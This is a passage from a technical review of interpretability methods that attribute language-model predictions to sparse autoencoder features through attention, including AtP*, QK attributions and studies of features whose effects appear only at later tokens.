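In the fourth row, the feature keeps the head from attending to the source. The gradient misses this just as badly, and the attention map wouldn't help, because a weight near zero looks as if nothing is happening. In the last row, the gradient predicts a change of 2.0 in a weight of only 0.5, so gradients through attention can also produce large false effects.

Averaging the gradient at several points between the two scores, which is called integrated gradients, fixes the problem in this example. With ten evenly spaced points between 8 and 0, the estimated change is 0.50, which is correct to four decimal places, but the method takes ten backward passes instead of one.

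### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that saturation causes errors in real models and proposed a less compute-intensive correction. They studied attribution patching (AtP), which estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, the model has to name the country for Barcelona in one prompt and for Beijing in the reference prompt. The estimate is the gradient times the difference between the two activations, so the attribution formula for removing a feature is the special case in which the replacement is zero.

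The components studied were neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at a particular token position. Testing each one directly would be impractical in a large model, because Chinchilla 70B, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

In Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were keys and queries. Replacing them often changed an attention weight substantially, which fits the saturation explanation. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a key at position $s$, they calculate how the replacement changes the attention weights at each later position, multiply those changes by the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to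 the weights, and add up the results:

$$\text{corrected effect} = \sum_{t \ge s} \sum_{j \le t} \Delta A_{tj}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{tj}}$$

In the saturation example, the weight on the source falls by 0.4997 and the gradient with respect to that weight is 4, so the estimate is 2.0, which is correct. In a real model, the later layers still introduce some error.

The obvious way to make this correction for keys takes computation proportional to the cube of the text's length, because changing one key affects the softmax at every later position. Kramár and colleagues found an equivalent calculation whose compute grows only with the square of the length, as attention's does. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

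The same method would take more computation for SAE features. Each key has one replacement, but 300 features may contribute to that key, and removing each feature gives a different softmax. A feature also enters the keys of every head in the layers above it, often after other layers have changed its contribution. Kramár and colleagues suggest SAE features as an application, but they tested only neurons and parts of attention heads.

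The second correction deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises a logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero and the component looks inactive.

To prevent this, the paper's GradDrop method repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, then averages the absolute values of the estimates and rescales them slightly. If the cancelling effects pass through different layers, dropping one of those layers leaves the other effect visible. This wouldn't always work for a feature like C from the previous section, which raises one later prediction and lowers the next. If the same layer carries both effects, GradDrop keeps or removes them together, and the random-sign method is more useful.

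GradDrop corrected three especially large misses among the neurons in Pythia-12B. For two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect. Components at positions before the last token cannot affect the final prediction directly, so any cancellation in their effects must be between indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\*, which combines both corrections, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, though it still missed a small minority. On the Barcelona prompt, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because different effects tend to cancel on different prompts. For such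 averages, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and no correction for neurons.

They also propose a way to estimate how large an effect the method could have missed. They set aside the components it ranks highest, replace random subsets of the rest, and use the results to calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest remaining effect. This would be useful before calling features inactive, because a near-zero attribution alone doesn't provide such a bound.

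These tests measured how well the method ranked components, not how accurately it estimated effect sizes. That evidence is enough if a researcher then checks the top candidates by direct replacement. It gives weaker support for using a summed sensitivity, because adding the estimated sizes over many positions can accumulate their errors.

### Why researchers freeze attention

If gradients through attention are so unreliable, it makes some sense to leave them out and study the value path on its own. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* does this with direct feature attribution. Its SAEs read the concatenated outputs $h$ of a layer's heads, before the output matrix. A feature's activation before the ReLU is therefore a sum of contributions from the heads, and with frozen attention each of those is a sum over source positions:

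$$w \cdot h_t = \sum_{\text{heads } n} \; \sum_{j \le t} A^{(n)}_{tj}\; w^{(n)} \cdot W_V^{(n)} x_j$$

Here $w$ is the feature's encoder vector, $w^{(n)}$ is the part that applies to head $n$'s output, and the formula omits the bias. Direct feature attribution traces a feature at a later position back to the earlier positions that supplied its content. The recursive version continues back through earlier attention layers and also freezes the scale of each normalisation step. The tool for GPT-2 Small traces only from one attention layer to another, because the MLPs in between are nonlinear.

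For the "board" feature discussed earlier, the position that the induction head copies from should get most of the credit. But if the text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the head attends to the earlier "board" because it follows "black". The information that "black" came before "board" gets no credit for directing the head, even though the feature would not be active without it.

Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar formula to trace transcoder features through attention heads. As in the value-path formula, the connection between two features includes a gain, but this gain depends only on the weights of the model and the transcoders. Researchers therefore don't need to run the model on any text to list which features could affect one another through a head.

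Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of a delayed effect in GPT-2 Small. In "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the next two digits should be higher than 37. The most important paths lead from features for two-digit numbers in the first layer, through one head in layer 9, to features in the MLP of layer 10. Those features raise the logits of later years. When Dunefsky and colleagues looked only at the weights, the strongest connections through the same head also came from features for two-digit numbers. They list frozen attention as a limitation of the method, and they explain how "37" affects the answer but not why the head attends to it.

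Freezing attention also makes effects add up exactly. If the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the set of active features are constant, and transcoders replace the MLPs, the remaining computation is linear. A feature's activation before the ReLU is then a constant plus the sum of contributions from earlier features, reconstruction errors and input embeddings. Attribution graphs for language models rely on this, and Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) use the same construction in *DifFRACT* for models that generate images. They also sum each feature's attributions over positions to make the graphs smaller. They note that this preserves the total exactly but can hide cancellations between positions, as the signed sum does for language models.

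Attributions that add up exactly can still fail to explain why the model gave its answer. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", and the attribution graph contains a direct edge from features on the "B" token to the logit for "B". This edge shows where the letter came from, but not why the model chose it over "A" or "C". They say that for many prompts, this missing information makes an attribution graph useless.

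The problem is worse for a feature score than for a graph, where a reader can at least see the unexplained edge. A feature that acts only through keys, like the one in the saturation example, has no edge to the output, so it gets a score of zero at every later position. The only sign of the omission is that ablating the feature gives a different result.

One result seems to favour frozen attention anyway. RelP, a modified form of attribution patching, replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method. In a transformer, this means computing a gradient with the attention weights, the normalisation scales and part of each activation function held constant, so no gradient flows through queries or keys. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must identify who received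 an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching.

RelP's better estimates don't show that freezing attention in particular helped, because RelP changes several things at once. Nanda had earlier blamed large activations and LayerNorm's nonlinearity for attribution patching's poor performance in the residual stream, and RelP also linearises LayerNorm. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP only with plain attribution patching, so their results don't show whether it would beat the version with a recomputed softmax.

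Still, freezing attention may well help on average. In a saturated head, the gradient through the softmax is nearly zero, so setting it to zero loses little. In an unsaturated head, freezing removes overestimates like the 2.0 in the last row of the table. But with attention frozen, the method can't find a pure routing feature, however large its effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for SAE features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to rank "have" above "has", so information about "secretaries" must reach a later token. RelP found sets of features that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and it used much less computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. So attribution with frozen attention can find delayed effects when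 the value path carries them. This result doesn't show how well the method would work on the multiple-choice question, where the model's answer depends on which token a head attends to.

### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

QK attributions explain the part that frozen attention leaves out. If we write the residual streams behind the query and the key as sums of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature at the reading position and one at the source:

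$$z_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{i,\,j} f_i(x_t)\,f_j(x_s)\,(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j) + \text{biases and errors}$$

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this decomposition in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Kamath and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and connected it to attribution graphs.

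The pairs that contain one source feature sum to the $a\,\kappa_t$ in the routing term, apart from the biases and errors. This sum is the contribution before the softmax, so saturation doesn't reduce it. The feature in the saturation example gets a QK attribution of 8 out of 8, even though its gradient is almost zero.

QK attributions don't show whether the attention matters, so Kamath and colleagues also compute head loadings. For an edge from an earlier feature to a later one, each head's loading is its share of the effect through the value path:

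$$\text{loading}_n = f_s\,f_t\,\left(d_t \cdot W_{OV}^{(n)} d_s\right) A^{(n)}_{ts}$$

where $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the two features' activations. A researcher can find the heads with the largest loadings for an important edge and then use QK attributions to find out why those heads attended to the source.

If two features are many layers apart, information can travel between them through a huge number of head combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and computing attributions only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one attention layer. But the edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, so some attributions may hold only for the prompt they were computed on.

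They tested the method on the prompt about Aunt Sally, which breaks off after the second "Aunt". They selected the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the last token, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. In those heads, they scaled the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the heads compute their attention scores, so the heads could still copy the name. Removing the feature in this way made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This is strong evidence of an effect through the routing path, because the experiment did not change the value path.

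The two paths can combine, as they do with a longer name. When the prompt mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" at the last token match a feature at "Sue" that marks the token after "Mary". To compute that feature, the model must first copy information from the first "Mary" to "Sue". The first "Mary" therefore affects the prediction through the value path and then the routing path. Attribution with frozen attention misses this effect too, even though attention copies information about "Mary" in the first step.

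In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer's letter attend to positions with "correct answer" features. They do this somewhat on any prompt, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by changing the "correct answer" features where the heads compute their keys. They suppressed the features at answer B, either alone or while adding them at A or C, and report that the experiments confirmed the mechanism. These features can affect the final answer without containing the letter that the model outputs.

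Which heads attend to a token can determine whether its features support one answer or the opposite. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads carry information from features at "banana", but one group attends there when the colour matches the object and another when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues took the "yellow" prompt and replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". A score for the "banana" features computed with frozen attention would describe only one of these cases and would not show that different attention could reverse the answer.

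A large QK attribution doesn't always mean a large effect on attention. Suppose a query feature adds 8 to every token's score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so none of the weights change. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain attention weights, because each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. They calculate positive and negative attributions for every position, but have no automatic way to find the important negative ones.

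For two chosen tokens $s$ and $r$, though, the comparison is exact:

$$\log \frac{A_{ts}}{A_{tr}} = z_{ts} - z_{tr}$$

Subtracting the QK attributions for answer A from those for answer B shows which features made the head attend more to B than to A, even when the softmax is saturated. As with a difference between two logits, the result depends on which alternative B is compared with. The method works well for a question with three possible answers but less well for a text with hundreds of tokens, where no single alternative may matter much.

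### Training a model to use fewer connections

Another approach is to simplify the model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to each connection between two tokens in an attention head, and a closed gate sets that connection to exactly zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target.

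For GPT-2, only 0.22% of the connections stayed open, and the target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. For OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original model. The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets.

In attribution graphs for GPT-2, the sparse version of the model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution of an edge between features. Building a graph for the sparse model took minutes instead of hours, because most connections had an attribution of exactly zero and needed no calculation. These averages come from only ten graphs, all for short tasks.

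In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "opposite" and "large" affect the keys in the five heads that carry information about "large" to the last token. So the "large" features supply the content that the heads copy and also help determine where those heads attend.

However, training the sparse model may have moved a computation from forty heads to five, or replaced it with a simpler one, so a feature's score in that model may not match its score in the original. An attribution of zero through a closed gate also covers only the value path. If a feature keeps the gate closed, removing that feature could open the gate and change the later prediction.

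### When other heads compensate

Ablation recomputes the softmax at every layer, so it includes the routing path and isn't affected by saturated gradients. But it can understate what a feature did in the original run. Suppose a feature directs one head to "Sally", and that head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Sally" at the end of the prompt. Without the feature, the head attends elsewhere, but a head in a later layer then attends to "Sally" and restores 1.5. The ablation effect is 0.5, although the first head contributed 2.0 in the original run.

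This can happen if the later head's query depends on whether the name has already arrived. If the first head has copied "Sally" to the last token, the later head doesn't attend to the name. If it hasn't, the later head's query matches the name and the head copies it. Kamath and colleagues suspect something like this explains why their Aunt Sally intervention needed fewer heads once they froze the others, but leave a detailed study to future work.

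Kramár and colleagues discuss the same problem, citing McGrath and colleagues (2023). They judge attribution patching by how well it predicts the effect of replacing a component, and that effect is smaller when later components compensate. Their tests would therefore not count a component as missed if other parts of the model compensated for it. They expect GradDrop to help somewhat, because one of its backward passes leaves out the layer that compensates.

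When two features raise the same attention score, removing only one can have little effect, even if no later head changes its behaviour. Suppose each feature adds 8 to the source's score in the two-token example, for a total of 16. Removing either one leaves a score of 8 and a weight of 0.9997, so the logit falls by only about 0.001, whereas removing both lowers it by 2.0. This may be common, because Kamath and colleagues found that many independent pairs of features often contribute to the same attention score.

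Rerunning the model with different parts fixed can separate these effects. To measure the value path, a researcher removes the feature and keeps every attention weight at its original value. To measure the routing path through selected heads, the researcher removes the feature only from those heads' keys and queries and freezes the attention of all other heads. If the effect shrinks when the other heads are unfrozen, they are probably compensating. To test features that may overlap, the researcher also removes them together.

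Letting the other heads respond is the better test when the goal is to remove a behaviour by deleting a feature, because those heads will also respond in the edited model. Preventing them from responding is better for explaining how the model produced a particular answer, since the compensating head did little or nothing in the original run.

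## Which features stop looking inactive

A researcher has to measure each feature's effect on both the prediction at its own position and later predictions to find the features that only seem inactive. Rofin and colleagues did this for most of the features in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The ten ordinary features they list all change the immediate prediction more than the later ones combined, so a score based only on that prediction would detect them. A few other features have later effects hundreds or thousands of times larger than their immediate effect. Four more studies from 2026 are relevant, but two of them don't measure anything at later positions.

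### The ratio of later to immediate effects

Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence between the model's predictions at position $t$ with and without a feature at source position $s$. Rofin and colleagues define

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{t > s} D_t}{D_s}$$

A feature with $Q$ below 1 mostly changes the immediate prediction, and one with $Q$ above 1 mostly changes later predictions. $Q$ also estimates how the pre-cached and direct training signals compare near the end of training, but that estimate relies on a first-order approximation and assumes that the model fits its data perfectly. Neither matters if we use $Q$ only to describe effects in the finished model.

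The SAE has 16,384 features and reads the residual stream at layer 15. For each feature, Rofin and colleagues chose a varied set of texts in which it is most active, using Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. They ablated the feature only at the token where its activation peaked, measured the effect over the ten following tokens, and averaged $Q$ over the texts.

They then dropped features whose summed divergence averaged less than 0.05, which left 14,565. The sum probably includes the immediate prediction, although the printed formula seems to leave it out. Without it, a feature with a $Q$ of 0.002, the lowest they report, would need an immediate divergence of about 25 in at least one text, which is implausibly large. If the sum does include it, about 11% of the dictionary still looked inactive after ten more tokens.

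Rofin and colleagues draw their ordinary examples from features with $Q$ between 0.1 and 1.1. At 0.1, 91% of the measured divergence is at the feature's own position, and at 1.1 it is still 48%. The features at the two ends of the distribution are very different:

| $Q$ | Automatic description of the feature |
|---|---|
| 13,711 | Programming terms, particularly class and method definitions |
| 6,946 | Web development, particularly dependencies and libraries |
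| 1,854 | Software usage rights, permissions and licensing |
| 757 | Colons or punctuation marks |
| 0.013 | Articles and determiners before nouns |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 0.006 | French pronouns and their conjugations |
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |

Some of these make intuitive sense. "An" strongly restricts the next word but has much less effect on the words after it, whereas a class definition affects what the model should expect for many lines.

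### Why a very large ratio can mislead

The ratio $Q$ can be large because its denominator is tiny. Feature B from the earlier examples has a summed divergence of 0.38 at later positions and no immediate effect, so its $Q$ is infinite. If B changed the immediate logit by 0.01, its $Q$ would be about 30,000, and if the change were 0.001, about 3 million. The difference between those two immediate effects is negligible, but it changes $Q$ by a factor of 100.

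Averaging over texts makes this worse. Suppose a feature has a $Q$ of 0.5 in nineteen texts and 20,000 in the twentieth, where the immediate prediction does not change. Its average $Q$ is about 1,000, although its effect is mostly immediate in 95% of the texts.

The highest values in Gemma 2 2B may well come from tiny denominators. Rofin and colleagues model the logarithm of $Q$ as normally distributed. Even if the median of $Q$ were 1, the value of 13,711 would be 5.8 standard deviations above it on the log scale, using the wider of the two spreads they report. Fewer than one in ten thousand samples of 14,565 features would contain such a value by chance, so something other than ordinary variation between features probably produces it.

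One remedy is to report the later-position share of the total effect, $Q/(1+Q)$, which can't exceed 1. For B, this share would be nearly 100% whether the immediate effect were 0.01 or 0.001. Reporting the numerator and denominator of $Q$ separately would be better, since a feature with divergences of 0.0005 and 0.05 has the same ratio as one with 0.05 and 5.

### Code and formal text

Rofin and colleagues noticed that most features with extreme values concern programming or the formal structure of text. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, judge from each feature's automatic description whether it related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. The standard deviation of $\log Q$ was 1.63 ± 0.03 for these formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the others. If the log-normal model fits, about 95% of formal features lie within a factor of 24 of their median, compared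 with a factor of 11 for the others.

The wider spread doesn't show that formal features act later on average, because it includes features that act almost entirely on the next token. Rofin and colleagues suggest that models need pre-caching for tasks that resemble running a formal procedure, such as parsing code. That could explain the high values but not the low ones.

Predictability might explain both. The model predicts many tokens in code with near certainty, and KL divergence is small at those positions. $Q$ rises when the immediate next token is predictable, because the denominator shrinks, and falls when the later tokens are predictable, because the numerator shrinks. Comparing formal and other features at positions where the model is equally confident would show how much of the difference remains.

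Rofin and colleagues also steered the model with each feature, adding ten times its direction at every token and sampling 64 texts of 20 tokens. Steering with high-$Q$ features produced more code and punctuation than average, while steering with low-$Q$ features did not. When they split the features by how much code the steered model wrote, the spread of $\log Q$ was only slightly larger in the upper half (1.479 against 1.428). The difference was larger when they split the features by punctuation (1.519 against 1.351). These results support the link between high $Q$ and formal text, but they don't add evidence of delay, because the steering added the direction at every position, including the one making each prediction.

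### Later effects and predicting later tokens

Rofin and colleagues found that features with high $Q$, which act later, were less useful for predicting later tokens than features that act immediately. They trained a linear map to predict a token up to five places further ahead from the residual stream at layer 15, then measured how closely each feature's encoder vector aligned with the directions the map relied on most. This alignment was negatively correlated with $Q$ at every distance.

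Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which holds that the features that help with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. It does count against the simple idea that high-$Q$ features store upcoming words. But a feature can affect later predictions without identifying any later token. For instance, it may mark the start of a function so that attention can find that position 30 tokens later. Such a feature would be of little use to the linear map, however large its effect. The negative correlation is therefore better evidence about what high-$Q$ features contain than about whether they affect later predictions.

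### Describing a feature by its inputs and outputs

The term "locality bias" comes from *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automatic method for describing the parts of an attribution graph. *ADAG* applies the term to two common ways of interpreting a feature: reading the texts where it is most active, and reading its top tokens under the logit lens. Both assume that what happens at the feature's own token is enough to explain it.

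ADAG replaces them with two lists of numbers. For a feature with activation $a_s$ at source position $s$, the input profile estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The output profile estimates how much the activation contributes to each candidate token $v$ at a chosen output position $t$:

$$\text{input}_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} a_s \qquad\qquad \text{output}_v = a_s\,\frac{\partial y_{t,v}}{\partial a_s}$$

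Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $y_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$. When the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature active at "Dallas" can get a high output score for "Austin", even if it has no effect on the word right after "Dallas". ADAG groups features only if they are similar in both profiles, and a language model then describes each group.

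The output profile covers only the positions the researcher chooses and doesn't sum over them. It therefore has the same weakness as attribution to one chosen output, although a researcher can compute it for many outputs.

Arora and colleagues also measured how far effects travel in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual MLP neurons instead of SAE features. On the input side, they took 128 random neurons from each layer and searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, for the 20 passages that activated each neuron most. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

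On the output side, they used 100 documents and scored every neuron at every position by its contribution to the logit of the correct next token. For each prediction, they found the neuron in each layer with the largest contribution. In layer 0, this neuron was at an earlier token more than half of the time. The share was lower in later layers, partly because a neuron after the last attention layer can affect only its own position.

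The top neuron is at an earlier token more than half the time, but if every position were equally likely to contain it, that figure would be about 96% in documents of this length. So the current token is much more likely to contain the top neuron than any particular earlier token is. Still, many of the largest contributions come from earlier tokens, and an own-position score would leave these out.

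The share doesn't measure how many neurons would go from inactive to active, because the top neuron at an earlier token may also have a large effect at that token, and an own-position score would then already rate it as active. The method also uses RelP's modified gradients, so the measurements leave out the routing path. Including that path could raise or lower the share.

### What the weights reveal about attention

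Liu and Deng try to determine what a feature does from the model's weights alone, by multiplying the feature's vectors by four sets of weights. The first calculation is the logit lens. The second multiplies the encoder vector by the token embeddings, which shows which input tokens activate the feature. The other two multiply the decoder vector by the query and key matrices of each head in the next layer. The query calculation shows how the feature changes what its own position attends to, and the key calculation shows how it changes how strongly later positions attend to that position.

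Almost no early features in Llama-3.1-8B have coherent top tokens under the logit lens. The encoder side helps explain why, because many of these features match a coherent group of *input* tokens. The share that does so is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. These features identify the input the model has just processed, so there is no reason to expect them to promote a particular next word.

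Alignment with attention is greatest in the middle layers. In both Gemma-2 models, the average score between pairs of features is negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in between. In Llama, the scores are negative almost everywhere, but their magnitude also peaks in the middle layers. The sign matters little because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Liu and Deng then simulated attention between features, with every feature in the dictionary competing for each feature's attention. A *query specialist* is a feature that gives more than 95% of its attention to ten features in at least one head. A *key hub* is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most, again in at least one head.

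| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs | Key hubs with a cutoff of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Key hubs are better candidates for delayed effects than query specialists, because they can draw attention from later positions. A query specialist changes what its own position reads, so its effect can show up in the immediate prediction. The number of key hubs depends heavily on the cutoff, so these percentages don't estimate how many features an own-position score would miss.

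The simulation could also miss key hubs. On real text only a few hundred features are active at a token, but in the simulation each feature competes with at least 16,383 others. If an SAE splits one concept between two features, each gets a lower score than a single feature would. The analysis also covers only the next layer, so it can't find a feature that attention reads several layers later.

In the attention test mentioned earlier, Liu and Deng ablated key hubs in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The median change in average attention from later positions was between 0.0001 and 0.003, depending on the layer. These numbers are small partly because they are averages over all later positions, typically 50 to 80. An average drop of 0.0025 over 65 positions adds up to 0.16, which could be a tiny change everywhere or a substantial one at a single position.

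The ratio of 9 to 37 between key hubs and comparison features probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors and required both features to be active at the same token. But they don't describe matching the activations, and they tested each key hub at the token where it was most active, so the vector they removed was probably longer for the hub than for its comparison feature. They also measured attention weights and not later predictions, so their tests show that key hubs affect the routing path but not how much this changes the output.

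### Features for a single word

Two studies from July 2026 measure outputs only at token positions where a feature is active, so their results don't establish that the feature's effects are weak or scattered overall.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "Manhattan". They ablated these features on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured the change in the logit of each feature's own word, averaged over the positions where the feature was active. In 178 of 208 tested layers across five models, this logit fell significantly more than it did for comparison features of similar activation.

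The drops were small in early layers. With Google's GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they averaged 0.020 in the first quarter of layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Across all six models in the study, only 13% of the features for ordinary or proper nouns changed the logit of their word by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of those for numbers.

The other 87% of noun features aren't necessarily inactive. At the word "Manhattan", Cho and colleagues measure the logit of a *second* "Manhattan" right after the first, which a model rarely needs to predict. Numbers differ because a digit often follows an identical digit. At "Manhattan", a model is much more likely to need the information that it has just read that word, either to predict a different next word or so that attention can retrieve the name later. These noun features are therefore good candidates for large effects that the experiment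 didn't measure, but it can't show whether they have them.

Cho and colleagues also report that early-layer ablations cause 4 to 16 times as much downstream disruption as late-layer ones, where "downstream" means in deeper layers rather than at later tokens. They track the feature's word through the deeper layers with the logit lens.

Cho and colleagues' conclusion about redundancy has the same limit. With the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, the word's rank stayed within twice its original value after 96% to 98% of ablations. They take this as a sign that other features compensate. But they measured the rank at the same layer and position, so a feature that mainly supplies information to later tokens would also appear redundant. For the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2, the figure was 62% to 71%, so whether a feature looks inactive can depend on which SAE the researcher uses,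 even apart from any effects at later positions.

### Diffuse effects are not weak effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether removing a feature changes the logits in the same way in every context. They used three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. For each context, they ablated a feature at one position and recorded the change in all the logits *at that position*. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between the changes in different contexts:

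$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} \cos\left(\Delta_i, \Delta_k\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the vector of logit changes in context $i$ and $n$ is the number of contexts. If the feature always promotes the same tokens, $C$ is close to 1. If it promotes different tokens each time, $C$ is close to zero.

Some features are associated with facts, such as the country a city is in, and others with operations, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Few features of either type had effects in one consistent direction. The effects of fact features more often varied along a small number of directions, while those of operation features were mostly *diffuse*, meaning they had no simple shared structure.

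Diffuse effects can be very strong. Hoang and colleagues used prompts that teach the model to give certain labels for certain words. When they removed nine operation features together at the final token, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing other sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they activate, left an average accuracy of 93.6%. The effects are diffuse because the correct answer differs between prompts, so a copying feature promotes "enlarged" in one prompt and some other word in the next.

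The study doesn't cover later positions, so it can't show that delayed effects are also diffuse. But it suggests a problem for methods that average signed effects over texts, including the Jacobian lens. If a feature helps later positions copy whichever word fits the context, its average effect on any one word may be close to zero. Summed KL divergence would still detect the feature, because it doesn't require the same tokens to change each time.

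### No direct count yet

The five studies cover quite different outputs:

| Study | Models and layers | Output measured | Later predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 15 | All token probabilities, over a window of ten following tokens | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all layers | Logit of the correct next token at every position | Yes, without the routing path |
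| Liu and Deng | Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, selected layers | Attention weights in the next layer | No |
| Cho and colleagues | Six models, 208 layers in the main test | Logit of the feature's own word where it is active | No |
| Hoang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | All logits at the ablated position | No |

None of them gives, among its main results, the number of features that go from inactive to active when later positions count. To get that number, a researcher would set a cutoff for the immediate effect and another for the summed later effect, and sort every feature into one of four groups:

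| | Small later effect | Large later effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Small immediate effect** | Still looks inactive | Stops looking inactive |
| **Large immediate effect** | Active at its own position only | Active at both |

The experiment on Gemma 2 2B produced the measurements for this table, but the published $Q$ values aren't enough to fill it in. $Q$ is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large either effect is, and averaging over texts can hide an immediate effect that is present in most of them. Even the ten features with the highest $Q$ may therefore not belong in the top right cell.

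The count would also depend on which texts are used. Rofin and colleagues tested each feature where it was most active, and a feature that has an effect there may do very little at its usual activation. A second count on randomly chosen occurrences of each feature would show how common delayed effects are in ordinary use.

### Could the later effects be accumulated noise?

A sceptic could argue that many features enter the top right cell only because the researcher adds up small errors. Every estimate has some error, and a sum over hundreds of positions contains hundreds of them. Suppose a feature has no later effect, but each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 logits. Over 1,000 positions, the three main rules give these totals, next to those for feature B:

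| Rule | Noise only | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | Typically within ±0.32 | 2.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Summed KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.38 |

The sum of absolute values would rank pure noise above a feature that greatly changes one prediction. The signed sum and the summed divergence are much less prone to this error, but divergence is never negative, so its background level also grows with every extra position.

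Ablation avoids the error of the gradient approximation, but three other things can still produce a nonzero effect. Floating-point rounding can cause small differences between runs. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the predictions even if no feature is removed. And removing *any* vector of a given length from the residual stream disturbs later predictions somewhat, so a nonzero effect doesn't show that this particular feature matters.

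Hoang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the SAE's reconstruction in both the ablated run and the comparison run, so that the runs differ only in the ablated feature. Rofin and colleagues replace the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks the feature, but don't specify whether their comparison run also used a reconstruction. If it didn't, part of the divergence would come from the SAE's error, and some features could pass the filter because of that error alone.

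Published comparison features give a rough idea of the rest of the background. When Liu and Deng ablated features without coherent top tokens in Gemma-2-9B, the median divergence in the next-token prediction was 0.0001 to 0.0005. Eleven such changes would total at most 0.006, well below the cutoff of 0.05 in the Gemma 2 2B experiment. But those comparison features were probably less active than features at their peak. Small divergences grow with the square of the perturbation, so five times the activation would give about 25 times the divergence, for a total between 0.03 and 0.14. Background alone could conceivably carry a feature past the cutoff, but this evidence isn't conclusive because the numbers come from a different model and from immediate predictions.

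A matched control would settle it. For each feature, the researcher removes a different vector of *the same length* at the same token of the same text, and adds up the later effects over the same positions. Repeating this with $K$ different vectors gives a range of control totals $S_1, \ldots, S_K$. If the feature's own total is $S$, the share

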